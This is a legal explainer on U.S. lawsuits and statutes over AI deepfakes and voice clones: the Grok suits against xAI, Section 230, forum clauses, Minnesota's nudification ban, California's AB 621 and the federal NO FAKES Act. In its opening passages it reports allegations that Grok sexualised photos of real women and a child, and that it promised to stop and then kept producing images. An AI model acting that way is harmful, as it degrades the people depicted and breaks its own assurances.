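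Ashley St. Clair, a conservative influencer and the mother of one of Elon Musk's children, sued in a New York state court on 15 January. She alleges that Grok sexualised pictures of her, including one of her as a child, and that it promised to stop when she objected. She says xAI then retaliated by cutting off her income from X and producing many more images. Her objection to Grok would be evidence that xAI knew about the problem, so her case doesn't depend on the chatbot's promise being binding.

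### Is a generated image the company's own content?

Section 230 protects a company against claims over information that someone else provided. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) identifies the Tennessee case as a possible test of how far that protection extends. No judge in the Grok cases appears to have ruled on this yet.

When a user types "remove her clothes" under a photograph, often someone else's, Grok generates the body, pose and lighting, then posts the result from its own account. xAI blames the users. Its terms forbid undressing real people, and Musk said that anyone who used Grok this way would "suffer consequences". Its lawyers could argue that the user's instruction made the picture unlawful, and that Grok, like photo-editing software, does what its user tells it.

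The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument. A realistic picture of a woman humiliates her in a way that a crude instruction nobody carries out does not. Grok makes that picture for the user, who would have to make it himself in an ordinary photo editor. If Meta can lose its protection because its software may have improved a scammer's caption, it would be odd for xAI to keep its protection after generating the whole image.

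But calling the image xAI's own content creates another difficulty for the plaintiffs. Their defamation claim treats Grok's output as a statement, while their design claim treats Grok as a product. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit ruled against two readers who had fallen seriously ill after relying on a mushroom guide, holding that product liability did not cover the ideas in a book. xAI could argue that a picture is also expression and that the First Amendment limits what a court can do about it.

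In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a suit over a teenager's death after conversations with a chatbot, a Florida federal judge was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. She let product claims about the app's design go ahead. Jane Doe's lawyers allege some defects that don't depend on what a picture expresses. They say xAI should not have let Grok post edits publicly by itself, and should have enabled it to delete a post when the person shown asked.

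### Which court hears the case

Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in northern Texas. When a judge transfers a case under a valid clause like this, the new court doesn't have to follow the choice-of-law rules of the state where the victim filed, so she may lose the benefit of that state's law. Goldman told KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) that X was "doing a form of judge shopping", since its headquarters are not in northern Texas.

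xAI moved St. Clair's case to federal court, where a judge ordered its transfer to Texas. In July the judge refused to pause the transfer while she asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, to intervene, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026).

In Jane Doe's case, xAI said the three plaintiffs with X accounts had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices of updated terms and had kept using X. It also said three judges in the district had already enforced the clause. The plaintiffs answered that xAI had no screenshots of the sign-up screens and couldn't say which screens each plaintiff had seen. They also pointed out that the New Jersey man had joined in 2009, under terms that didn't bind him to later changes. The fourth plaintiff isn't alleged to use X.

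xAI also asked for a pause because of related criminal proceedings, probably those against the fourth plaintiff's father. Federal law can require a civil suit over injuries to a child to wait until a prosecution over the same events has ended. On 28 September Pitts, who is also the judge in Forrest's case, refused both the pause and the transfer, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported.

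Another judge in the district had refused a transfer in August, in the privacy case *Skaggs v. X.AI*. She held that Grok's sign-up page and chat screen had not shown the terms conspicuously enough to form a contract, according to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint* (2026). These decisions depend on details such as the size and colour of a link, so plaintiffs should save screenshots of the sign-up page and any notices before the company redesigns them. They should also contest the transfer. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), the plaintiff filed no response, and the judge sent his case to Texas.

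### Suing without giving a name

A woman who sues over a sexual deepfake under her own name may lead thousands of people to look for it. American courts normally require real names. To use a pseudonym in the western states, a plaintiff must show that her need for anonymity outweighs the harm to the other side and the public's interest in knowing who she is, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in *Doe v. Tea Dating Advice, Inc* (2025).

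In May xAI asked the court to make Jane Doe and the others reveal their identities, arguing that they hadn't shown they needed pseudonyms. Pitts refused on 30 July. He found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. He also reasoned that publishing their names could lead strangers to the images they were suing over, internetcases reports. xAI could still learn who they were during discovery and had not shown that pseudonyms would add much to its costs.

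The protection may not last, because Pitts left open the possibility of requiring full names at trial to limit any juror bias. A victim who could not bear to be named should tell her lawyer at the start, since it might affect whether she settles.

### xAI's own lawsuits

xAI has also gone to court as a plaintiff. It sued St. Clair in Texas on the day she sued in New York, alleging that she had broken X's terms by choosing a New York court. In August it was asking the Texas judge to keep that suit alive, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*. If a company can recover its costs from a user who files in the wrong state, a victim without money may decide not to sue at all. Someone in that position should ask a lawyer about the forum clause before filing.

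In July xAI sued Terry Harwood, a Grok user it accuses of making child sexual abuse material. It wants him to pay what his victims' lawsuits cost it, under an indemnification clause in its terms, by which users promise to cover costs their conduct causes the company. In the filing, xAI says it has suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to the national center in 2026, leading to at least 244 arrests.

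Those numbers support xAI's claim that it enforces its rules, but they also show how often people have used its service for suspected abuse. Techdirt's Mike Masnick criticizes xAI for suing after its chief treated the trend as a joke, asking Grok for a bikini picture of himself and calling the result "perfect". The suit could even help Harwood's victims. In claims against xAI, they can cite its allegation that he made the images with Grok, which saves them from having to prove which software he used.

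### What plaintiffs have obtained

As of early December 2026, no plaintiff in the Grok cases appears to have obtained damages, a settlement or a court order changing how Grok works. Jane Doe and her fellow plaintiffs have won the right to keep their case in California and, for now, to stay anonymous. Forrest has won legal fees and a presumption that stands in for missing evidence, but no court has ruled that Meta is liable.

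Pressure from outside these suits has changed more than the suits have. xAI limited Grok within weeks, while politicians and regulators were condemning it. In September, xAI failed to block a Minnesota law against nudification tools, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026).

### What a design-defect claim requires

The design claim is the most ambitious in the Grok cases because it could make a company pay without proof that it knew about a particular image. Who has to prove what depends on the state:

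| | The plaintiff must prove | Who must prove that the risks outweigh the benefits, or the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| California | Grok's design was a substantial factor in harming her | xAI must prove that the benefits outweigh the risks |
| New York | Grok was not reasonably safe, a safer design was feasible, and the defect was a substantial factor in harming her | The plaintiff |
| Texas | A defect caused the harm, and a safer alternative design existed | The plaintiff |

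Under California's second test, a plaintiff can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. That test may not fit well here, since the people who used Grok to undress women in images expected it to do so.

The table shows why the forum clause matters. If the evidence on Grok's risks and benefits is evenly balanced, xAI loses under California's rule, because it has the burden of proof, while the plaintiff loses under the New York and Texas rules.

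A safer design shouldn't be hard to identify, because the relevant comparison is between Grok with and without a block on sexualised edits of real people. xAI's lawyers could say that filters also block harmless edits, and that no tool can reliably check whether the person in a photograph has consented. But while adult performers who want such images of themselves would lose something, someone who wants a new background for a holiday photograph would lose almost nothing. xAI's own restrictions of 15 January are also relevant, because in federal court a plaintiff can use a later safety measure to show that a safer design was possible if the company denies it. She can't use it to prove that the earlier design was defective.

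xAI can argue that Grok did not cause the harm because the user would have gone to another nudification tool if Grok had refused. That may be true of someone determined to harm a particular woman. It is less convincing for people who joined a public trend because it took one short reply, and another tool would not have posted the result under the woman's photograph.

The kind of harm may be the biggest obstacle. Product liability developed around physical injuries such as burns and broken bones, and courts have been reluctant to apply it to distress or lost income alone. Jane Doe claims anxiety, damage to her reputation and the loss of five hours' pay. Her lawyers will have to persuade a judge that product liability covers these harms before a jury can consider Grok's risks.

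## State statutes: Tennessee, New York, California and Minnesota

Some state legislatures have created new legal claims with AI copies in mind, so victims don't have to rely on older law such as product liability. These laws settle questions that earlier plaintiffs had to argue, such as whether a clone counts as someone's voice. Most of them cover only one kind of copy or one kind of victim, which leaves large gaps.

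### Tennessee's right in a voice

Tennessee's Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security (ELVIS) Act took effect on 1 July 2024. Under the Act, every individual has a property right in their name, photograph, voice and likeness. "Voice" includes a simulation that people can readily identify as a particular person's. Bette Midler lost her claim under California's publicity statute because the commercial used a backing singer imitating her, not her own voice. The Tennessee definition seems to remove that obstacle.

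A victim has three possible claims:

- **Advertising and sales.** The defendant knowingly used her voice or likeness to advertise, sell something or raise money, and she hadn't consented.
- **Publication.** The defendant made her voice or likeness available to the public, knowing that she hadn't authorised it. She doesn't have to show any commercial purpose.
- **Tools.** The defendant supplied software or a service whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce people's photographs, voices or likenesses without authorisation.

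The tool claim doesn't mention knowledge, so the parties would mostly argue about what the tool is for. The claim would cover a website that offers hundreds of celebrity clones without permission. It probably wouldn't cover a general text-to-speech program, even if some customers upload a stranger's voice, because most people use such a program for ordinary narration. If nearly all of Lovo's stock voices came from people who had agreed, Lehrman and Sage could not have used this claim against it. The publication claim would have suited them better, at least for anything Lovo sold after their lawyer's letter, though Lovo might still have argued that it honestly relied on Fiverr's terms.

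The Act exempts news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment protects them. A defendant who relies on an exemption normally has to prove that it applies. A plaintiff who wins can get an order stopping the use, her actual losses and the defendant's profits. A famous singer can use the fee she would have charged to show her losses, but because there is no minimum award, a teacher whose voice has never earned anything may win an order and very little money. Record companies can also sue for artists under exclusive contract, so an artist may not have to pay for the case herself.

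### Contracts that sign away a replica

New York and California both passed laws in 2024 about performers who sign away their voice or face without realising it. California's is AB 2602, and both apply to performances from 1 January 2025. A clause in a contract for personal or professional services is unenforceable if all of these are true:

1. It lets the other side use a digital replica for work that the person would otherwise have done in person.
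2. It doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.
3. Neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person in the negotiations.

An audiobook narrator might sign a publisher's standard form that allows use of her voice "in any technology now known or later invented". If she had no lawyer or union, she can ask a court to disregard the clause. If a lawyer negotiated her replica rights and the commercial terms were clear, the clause may stand even if it describes the uses vaguely.

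Both laws remove a defence, since the publisher can no longer cite the clause as her consent, but neither sets an award for her to claim. To recover money, she still needs a separate claim, such as breach of contract or, in New York, one under sections 50 and 51 of the Civil Rights Law.

New York gives fashion models stronger protection. *New York Regulates AI-Generated and Posthumous Images* (Hilfer, 2026) explains that since June 2025, anyone who wants to use an AI replica of a model has needed her clear written consent, separate from her agreement with an agency. The consent must state the scope, purpose, pay and duration of the use. A model can sue or complain to the state's labour department, and she may receive extra damages of up to 300% of her actual loss. If a brand used her replica instead of paying her $2,000 for a day's work, that could add up to $6,000.

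### Copies of the dead, and performers who never lived

New York has protected some dead performers from digital replicas since 2021, and it strengthened the law in December 2025. According to Hilfer, anyone who wants to use a highly realistic computer-made copy of a dead person's voice or likeness now needs consent from the heirs or whoever holds the rights. The heirs can win the greater of $2,000 or their actual losses, plus profits and punitive damages. The law covers only people who lived in New York when they died, regardless of where they worked or where the company that copied them is based.

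California's AB 1836, in force since January 2025, sets a higher minimum of $10,000. It covers replicas in films, other audiovisual works and sound recordings for 70 years after a person's death. The person's name, voice or likeness must have had commercial value, so the law helps an actor's estate much more than the parents of a dead teenager. Heirs can generally recover damages only for uses that occur after they register their claim with the state. The law exempts news, commentary, satire and parody, along with documentaries and biographical works that aren't passed off as genuine recordings.

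New York's law on "synthetic performers", in force since 9 June 2026, does little to help victims of deepfakes. It requires a conspicuous disclosure when an advertisement contains an AI-generated performer and the person who made the advertisement knows it. The law covers only performers whom nobody would recognise as an identifiable real person, so it doesn't apply to a deepfake of a particular actress. Audio advertisements are exempt. The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for later ones. Someone who thinks an invented performer was modelled on them could use the disclosure as evidence that the advertiser used AI.

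### California's AB 621

Since 2020 California has let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The plaintiff must show that the material depicts her nude or in sexual conduct, that the defendant intentionally disclosed it, and that he knew she hadn't consented. If he also made it, she need only show that he should have known she hadn't consented. A picture in a bikini, like the one of Jane Doe, probably doesn't qualify.

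AB 621, in force since January 2026, extends the claim to anyone who knowingly or recklessly helps the people responsible. Its most useful provision for victims covers companies that keep a deepfake pornography service running, such as its web host or payment processor. If a victim or public prosecutor sends such a company evidence of what the service does, and the company is still supplying it 30 days later, the law presumes that the company is also in violation.

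Suppose a nurse finds that a nudification site takes card payments through a small processor. She sends the processor a letter with screenshots of the site's home page, its price list and the fake of her. On day 31 the site still takes payments. In court she can rely on the letter, the date it arrived and a screenshot of the checkout page, without having to prove what anyone at the processor was thinking. The processor then has to rebut the presumption, perhaps by showing that it had cut off the site and that someone else was handling the payments. A web host would probably also invoke Section 230, but a payment processor has a weaker argument under that law because it doesn't publish anything.

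Instead of proving her losses, a plaintiff can ask for between $1,500 and $50,000, compared with a $750 minimum for a publicity claim. If the defendant acted with malice, she can ask for up to $250,000. She can also ask for punitive damages and lawyers' fees. Public prosecutors can bring their own cases for civil penalties.

### Minnesota's ban on the tools

MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law* notes that Texas and California have also passed laws aimed at operators of nudification tools, but Minnesota was the first state to ban the technology outright. Legislators heard from three women. The same man, a trusted friend, had put pictures of all three through AI software. One of them, Jessica Guistolise, said he had done this to more than 80 other women. Another, Megan Hurley, said she had missed two months of work and gone into debt. The legislature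 passed the ban with one vote against, and Governor Tim Walz signed it in May 2026.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, app or other service from letting users "nudify" an image or doing it for them. It also prohibits advertising such a service. Nudifying means altering or generating an image to show an intimate part that the original didn't, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person shown.

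That person can sue. She has to prove that she is identifiable, that the image meets the definition, and that the defendant's service made it. She doesn't have to prove that the company knew about the image, that she refused consent, or that anyone else ever saw it. Unlike the Take It Down Act, this law covers a fake that a man makes and keeps on his phone. The hardest part will often be showing which tool he used, which may require his phone or payment records.

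The company can defend itself by showing that its software requires "technical skill", meaning that a human must use substantial skill and judgement to direct the result. This protects ordinary photo editors. A victim can recover up to three times her actual losses, including mental anguish, plus punitive damages and legal fees. If she lost $10,000 in wages and spent $2,000 on therapy, the award for those losses could reach $36,000.

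The attorney general can also seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. That money goes to organisations that help crime victims. The law applies only to claims that arose on or after 1 August 2026, so it does not cover the women whose pictures Grok altered last winter.

A court can hear the case if either party resides in Minnesota. A woman in Moorhead, Minnesota, could therefore sue a nudification company based elsewhere, subject to the usual constitutional limits on suing out-of-state companies. A woman across the river in Fargo, North Dakota, could sue under the ban only if the company resided in Minnesota.

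### Is the ban too broad?

xAI sued Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argues that the ban restricts speech because of its content, and so has to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. The state would have to show that it has a compelling interest and that no less restrictive law would work as well. The state answers in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) that the ban regulates what a tool can do, as a ban on lock picks would. On that view a gentler test applies, and the law is valid if it doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary.

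xAI accepts that Minnesota has a legitimate interest in stopping fake nudes of people who haven't consented. Its case is that the ban covers a great deal else.

One complaint about Minnesota's AI nudification ban is that it defines intimate parts too broadly. Jeff Kosseff, a First Amendment scholar, points out in MPR News' *First Amendment questions at center of lawsuit against Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) that the definition includes the inner thigh. xAI says the law would cover shirtless men and people in swimwear. Gizmodo describes xAI's example, which depicts two governors, J.B. Pritzker and Chris Christie, as sumo wrestlers. The state replies that the harm lies in showing a body part that the person chose not to show. A competitive swimmer who poses in a Speedo has chosen to show his body, but a man photographed in a suit has not. The state also suggests that Minnesota's supreme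 court could read the definition more narrowly.

The state's two answers on satire are hard to reconcile. Its lawyers say that a picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman is fine if someone makes it without automatic tools, for example in Photoshop, which implies that making it with Grok is illegal. They also say that the law fully exempts parody, because nobody would take a parody for real. But the test is whether viewers would believe that the body part is his, and they might well believe that while understanding that he never entered a wrestling ring.

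xAI's best argument is that the ban applies even if the person shown consents. The state answers that an adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one. That works for most people, but not for a woman who wants a realistic preview of breast reconstruction, because she can't photograph the result yet. An exception for people who consent would meet the objection, although companies would then have to check who was in each picture.

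xAI also objects that a company is liable even if it forbids nudification and tries to prevent it. Suppose its filter stops 99.9% of a million attempts in a year. The other 1,000 images could bring penalties of up to $500 million. A judge could set a far lower figure, but a company has to plan for the risk. The state replies that xAI evidently knows how to find illegal uses, since it reports so many of them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, and yet it hasn't stopped them.

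Finally, xAI says that existing laws on publishing such images are enough. The state compares relying on those laws to setting out buckets under a leak instead of fixing it. A removal law works only after someone has found the image, and more than half of victims don't know who made the images of them.

xAI may lose even if some of its examples are right. It wants the court to strike down the whole law before anyone has enforced it, so it has to show that the unconstitutional uses are substantial compared with the lawful ones. If the ban stopped 1,000 images, of which 900 were child abuse material or fakes of women who didn't consent and 100 were satire or consensual, the law would probably survive, and the makers of the other 100 could challenge its use against them. xAI hasn't produced such figures. The state cites an estimate from RAINN, an organisation that campaigns against sexual violence,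 that 96% of manipulated images in 2023 were sexually explicit and non-consensual. That estimate may not reflect what people ask Grok to do, since users also request pictures of shirtless politicians.

The state also argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake and can't assert the speech rights of users it bans for doing what the law forbids. Kosseff expects courts to need years to decide whether the company, the person who writes the prompt or the viewer holds these rights. He thinks Minnesota is in a better position than California was when a court blocked much of its election deepfake law, because political speech gets the strongest protection.

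The ban leaves Section 230's protection unchanged, so a company sued by a victim could also invoke that law as a defence. The argument looks weak for a company whose own software generates the image, as with the Grok cases in California, but stronger for a social network that only ran someone else's advertisement for a nudification app.

### The ruling and the appeal

Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July, noting in a two-page *Order* (2026) that the company had waited nearly three months after the governor signed the law. On 4 September he refused a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law while the case continued. He reasoned that a company that "genuinely feared irreparable harm" would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He also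 found that the public interest tipped "steeply in favor of the State", given the undisputed harm the technology causes.

The judge didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* reports that he called the issues complex and left them for later in the case. So the ruling that Ellison celebrated gives little guidance on whether the law will last.

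On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, put the ban on hold while xAI appeals. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. Judges who grant such an order usually think the company has a fair chance of winning, but these judges may also have disagreed with Frank about the delay. xAI waited much less time than the legislator who challenged Minnesota's law on election deepfakes. Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026) reported that the same court refused to block that law in February, partly because the legislator had waited 16 months.

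The hold might not stop victims from suing. xAI sued only the attorney general, and an injunction normally binds just the defendant and people acting with him. But any company a victim sued would raise the same First Amendment arguments, and a state judge might wait for the appeal.

### No judgments so far

By early December 2026, nobody appears to have won a judgment under any of the laws in this section. Minnesota's ban was in force for only two months before the hold, and AB 621 is less than a year old. The ELVIS Act has been in force longer, but cases can settle privately, and a victim with no lost fees has little money to gain from suing. The contract laws may be working without court cases if companies now write clearer clauses.

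After Minnesota's ban took effect, it led xAI to alter Grok for users in the state without a court judgment, according to Ticong (2026) in *Minnesota’s AI ‘Nudification’ Law Already Changed Grok*. The change protects people from users in Minnesota, but someone in Wisconsin could still upload a Minnesotan's photograph to Grok.

### One song in four states

Suppose a wedding singer falls out with her guitarist. He clones her voice from old rehearsal recordings, uses it to sing his new songs, and posts them free under her name. He runs no advertisements and sells nothing, and the songs don't insult her. Her rights depend largely on which state she lived in when the songs came out, because courts usually give that the most weight when deciding which state's law applies.

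| Where she lives | Can she sue over the copied voice? |
|---|---|
| Tennessee | Yes, under the ELVIS Act, if she proves that he knew she hadn't authorised it |
| New York | Probably not, because sections 50 and 51 cover only advertising and trade |
| California | Not under the publicity statute, which requires advertising or sales. The judge-made claim may work if she shows that he gained something, such as attention |
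| Minnesota | Not under the 2026 ban, which covers only images and videos. She would have to rely on the state's judge-made privacy law |

In Tennessee, she could prove what he knew with a text message telling him to take the songs down. If she had moved to New York a month before he posted them, the same message would probably not help her. If he then began selling the songs there, she could argue that the sales were trade, and she would have a year from the first sale to file.

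## Federal bills: the NO FAKES Act and the DEFIANCE Act

No federal law gives people a general right in their voice, so their rights vary by state. Two bills in Congress would let victims of AI copies sue under federal law. The NO FAKES Act would apply to realistic copies of a person's voice or appearance. The DEFIANCE Act would apply to sexual deepfakes, which an existing federal law on intimate images may not cover.

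### The right that NO FAKES would create

The Senate Judiciary Committee amended and approved the NO FAKES Act on 18 June 2026. The amended text, the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), would give every individual a property right to authorise digital replicas of themselves. A replica must be newly created, computer-generated, "highly realistic" and readily identifiable as a particular person. It must also show that person in a performance they never gave, or materially alter the fundamental character of one they did give. The bill would not cover a human imitator, such as the backing singer who imitated Bette Midler, because the imitation isn't computer-generated.

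People could license this right but couldn't sell it during their lifetime, and creditors couldn't take it from them in a bankruptcy. A licence for a living adult would have three limits:

- It can last at most 10 years.
- The person must sign it themselves. The committee dropped wording that would have let an agent sign for them.
- It must describe the intended uses in reasonably specific terms.

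A licence for a child can last at most five years, ends when the child turns 18, and needs a court's approval. None of these limits apply if a union agreement covering digital replicas governs the licence.

The requirement for a specific description would help in cases that Rothman calls "deceptively-authorized". Terms of service that let a website modify whatever users upload don't describe any particular replica, so they probably wouldn't count as a licence. California's contract law has a similar requirement, but only for people who weren't represented by a lawyer or a union.

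The 10-year limit wouldn't stop a company from using replicas it had already made under a licence, as long as it followed the terms. For example, an actor who licensed his voice for a video game couldn't make the publisher withdraw the game after 10 years.

After a person's death, the right would pass to their heirs for 10 years, whether or not the person ever made money from it. The parents of a dead teenager would therefore have a claim, which they seldom have under California's law on dead performers. Heirs could renew the right for five years at a time, up to 70 years after the death, by showing authorised public use in the two years before each renewal. The committee made this easy for musicians' estates by counting a recording still on sale as use.

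### What a plaintiff would have to prove

A plaintiff suing the person who posted a replica would have to prove that it is a replica of her, that she hadn't authorised it, that he made it available to the public, and that he knew it was an unauthorised replica or wilfully avoided finding out. The bill sets no special standard of proof, so the usual civil one would apply. Someone who makes a replica and keeps it on his own computer wouldn't be liable.

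Knowledge is easy to prove against someone who cloned a voice without permission, but harder to prove against someone who shares the recording because they think it is real. The person sharing it would avoid liability by taking it down as soon as they practically could after learning it was fake. If they left it up, a dated message telling them it was fake would be valuable evidence that they knew.

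Under the NO FAKES Act, a plaintiff suing a platform over a user's post would have to show that the platform received a valid removal notice or a court order, or deliberately avoided receiving one. Section 230 wouldn't protect the platform, because the bill would classify the new right as intellectual property. Courts therefore wouldn't have to decide, as the Third Circuit did in *Hepp v. Facebook*, whether a right-of-publicity claim falls within Section 230's exception for intellectual property.

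An "AI-generated" label would be no defence. Plaintiffs would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have, compared with one year from publication in New York.

The bill also covers tools, but narrowly. A company would be liable if it knowingly offered a product that is primarily designed to copy "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without authorisation, has little other commercial use, or is marketed for that purpose. A website selling clones of named singers would be covered. A nudification tool that accepts anyone's photograph might not be, because it wasn't designed to copy particular people.

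The committee added an exception for accidental likenesses. It would apply only if the resemblance is pure coincidence and the person either isn't publicly recognised or has a voice or appearance with no commercial value. David Greene is probably publicly recognised and has a commercially valuable voice, so a company whose AI voice resembled his by chance couldn't use the exception. The company could still argue that it never knew the voice was a replica of him.

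### News, satire and other exclusions

The bill excludes several uses of a replica:

- news, public affairs and sports reporting, if the replica is the subject of the report or materially relevant to it
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
- "bona fide commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire, or parody", if the use is consistent with the public interest
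- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these, if the replica is relevant to the work they advertise

Libraries, archives and non-profit educational institutions would have separate protection. A defendant couldn't rely on the listed uses if the replica showed sexually explicit conduct.

The NO FAKES Act doesn't specify who must prove that an exclusion applies. Courts usually put that burden on the person who relies on an exception. But under the bill an excluded use isn't a violation, so a defendant could argue that the plaintiff must prove that no exclusion applies. The burden of proof could decide a close case, because it is hard to prove whether a joke is "bona fide" or "consistent with the public interest".

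### What a plaintiff could recover

A winning plaintiff would receive either a fixed sum or her actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sums for making a replica available are:

| Defendant | Fixed sum |
|---|---|
| An individual | $5,000 per work |
| A company that isn't an online service | $25,000 per work |
| An online service that tried in good faith to follow the removal rules | $25,000 per work |
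| An online service that didn't | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work |

The $750,000 that Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reported is therefore a maximum for platforms that neglect their duties. At $5,000 each, 150 displays or copies would reach it.

A winning plaintiff would also recover her lawyers' fees and could get an order stopping the use. A court could award punitive damages against a wilful defendant who acted with, for example, malice or fraud. The wedding singer, who had no clear claim in New York or Minnesota, could recover $25,000 without proving any financial loss if her guitarist posted five songs in her cloned voice.

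### Removal, step by step

NO FAKES would create a notice and takedown procedure for replicas of every kind, not only intimate images.

1. **The notice.** The victim writes to the agent whom the platform has registered with the Copyright Office. She signs the notice, identifies herself and the material, and gives her contact details. She also states that she believes in good faith that the replica is unauthorised and that no exclusion applies. She doesn't have to prove any of this. Someone writing on her behalf has to state under penalty of perjury that they have authority to do so. A site that relies on user uploads and fails to register an agent within 90 days would be presumed not to be acting in good faith, which could expose it to the $750,000 maximum.
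2. **Removal.** The platform has to remove the material "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", and tell both the victim and the uploader. There is no equivalent of the Take It Down Act's 48 hours. If she sues over a delay, the platform would probably have to prove that it acted quickly enough, since it is the one claiming the protection.
3. **Later copies.** User-upload sites also have to remove copies uploaded after they process the notice, if these match a digital fingerprint of the original. The site chooses the method, and a match has to be "effectively certain". An exact hash would meet that test but would miss edited copies. Copies that were already on the site aren't covered, so she should list every one she can find in the notice. The Take It Down Act has the opposite gap, since it doesn't clearly cover new uploads.
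4. **The counter-notice.** An uploader who objects has to state, under penalty of perjury, that the material isn't a replica, that its use was authorised, or that an exclusion or other defence applies, and explain any defence briefly. He must sign in person before a notary, give his address and phone number, and agree to be sued in federal court. He doesn't have to prove his point yet.
5. **Restoring the material.** The platform may then put the material back. If it chooses to, it has to send the victim the counter-notice and wait at least 14 days. If she sues in that time, the material stays down and the dispute moves to court.
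6. **False statements.** Anyone who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation in a notice or counter-notice owes the injured person $25,000, or their losses and legal fees if those are greater. Failing to consider the issues in good faith counts as a knowing misrepresentation. The injured person would have to prove that failure.

Donaldson (2026), in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, says the platform restores the content if nobody sues within 14 days. But the bill applies that timetable only to a platform that "opts to" restore the content, so even an uploader who files a valid counter-notice might never get the video back.

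A victim could also get a subpoena for the uploader's identity by giving a court clerk a copy of her notice and swearing that she wants the name only to protect her rights under the Act. Copyright owners can already do something similar, but the subject of a deepfake often doesn't own the photograph it was made from. The clerk would check the paperwork, but no judge would first weigh the uploader's interest in staying anonymous, which *Dendrite* requires.

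### What would happen to state laws

The bill would override state claims that protect a person's voice or likeness from digital replicas in an "expressive work", such as a song or film. Three groups of state laws would survive:

- claims over digital replicas that existed on 2 January 2025, under either a statute or court decisions
- statutes that specifically regulate sexually explicit or election-related replicas
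- claims against the makers of replica tools, if those claims existed on 2 January 2025

Tennessee's ELVIS Act would therefore survive, as Donaldson notes. The older publicity claims in California and New York would also survive, at least where courts already apply them to replicas. New York strengthened its law on dead performers in December 2025, after the cut-off, so heirs might be unable to rely on the newer parts in a dispute over a film.

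Minnesota's nudification ban is also too recent to qualify as an existing law on tools, so a victim would have to argue instead that it regulates sexually explicit replicas. But the federal definition the bill uses covers sex acts and lascivious displays of the genitals or pubic area, while Minnesota's ban extends to the inner thigh. A company could argue that NO FAKES overrides the ban where it goes beyond that definition. The victim could answer that the ban protects her from sexual abuse, which is a different interest from control of her likeness.

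NetChoice, a technology industry group, complains that the bill leaves too much state law in place. Its vice president Amy Bos told Roll Call that it "fails to deliver the uniform national standard its sponsors promised". Platforms would still have to follow the ELVIS Act in Tennessee. But a single standard would be worse for victims if it removed a stronger state claim.

### The case for the bill

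The sponsors argue that everyone needs this right. *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, quotes Senator Chris Coons saying it should apply "no matter if you're Taylor Swift or an 8th grader in Wilmington". The office lists endorsements from the recording industry, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and RAINN. SAG-AFTRA published an open letter with more than 16,000 signatures supporting the bill.

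The RIAA, the record companies' trade association, says the NO FAKES Act would reduce litigation while protecting free expression. Its chairman, Mitch Glazier, also cited a figure that 92% of consumers worry about the effects of deepfakes, according to IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The figure doesn't measure support for the bill.

OpenAI, YouTube and TikTok support the bill too, although it would expose platforms to new lawsuits. In return, it would protect platforms that follow the removal procedure, and they would have no duty to search for replicas apart from matching later copies. A company that makes a general-purpose voice or image generator wouldn't be liable merely for supplying it.

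### The free-speech dispute

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, opposes the bill. Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that it would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms. CyberScoop reported that senators and outside groups fear powerful people could use the bill to suppress speech. When the committee approved it, four senators on the committee raised concerns: Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt, and Democrat Alex Padilla. Padilla thought the amended version was much better but wanted its duties to fit services of different kinds and sizes.

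Bos argues that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful content. The Take It Down Act has the same problem. Supporters can point to the exclusions, the counter-notice and the $25,000 penalty for false notices. They can also point out that platforms would owe only actual damages for honest mistakes.

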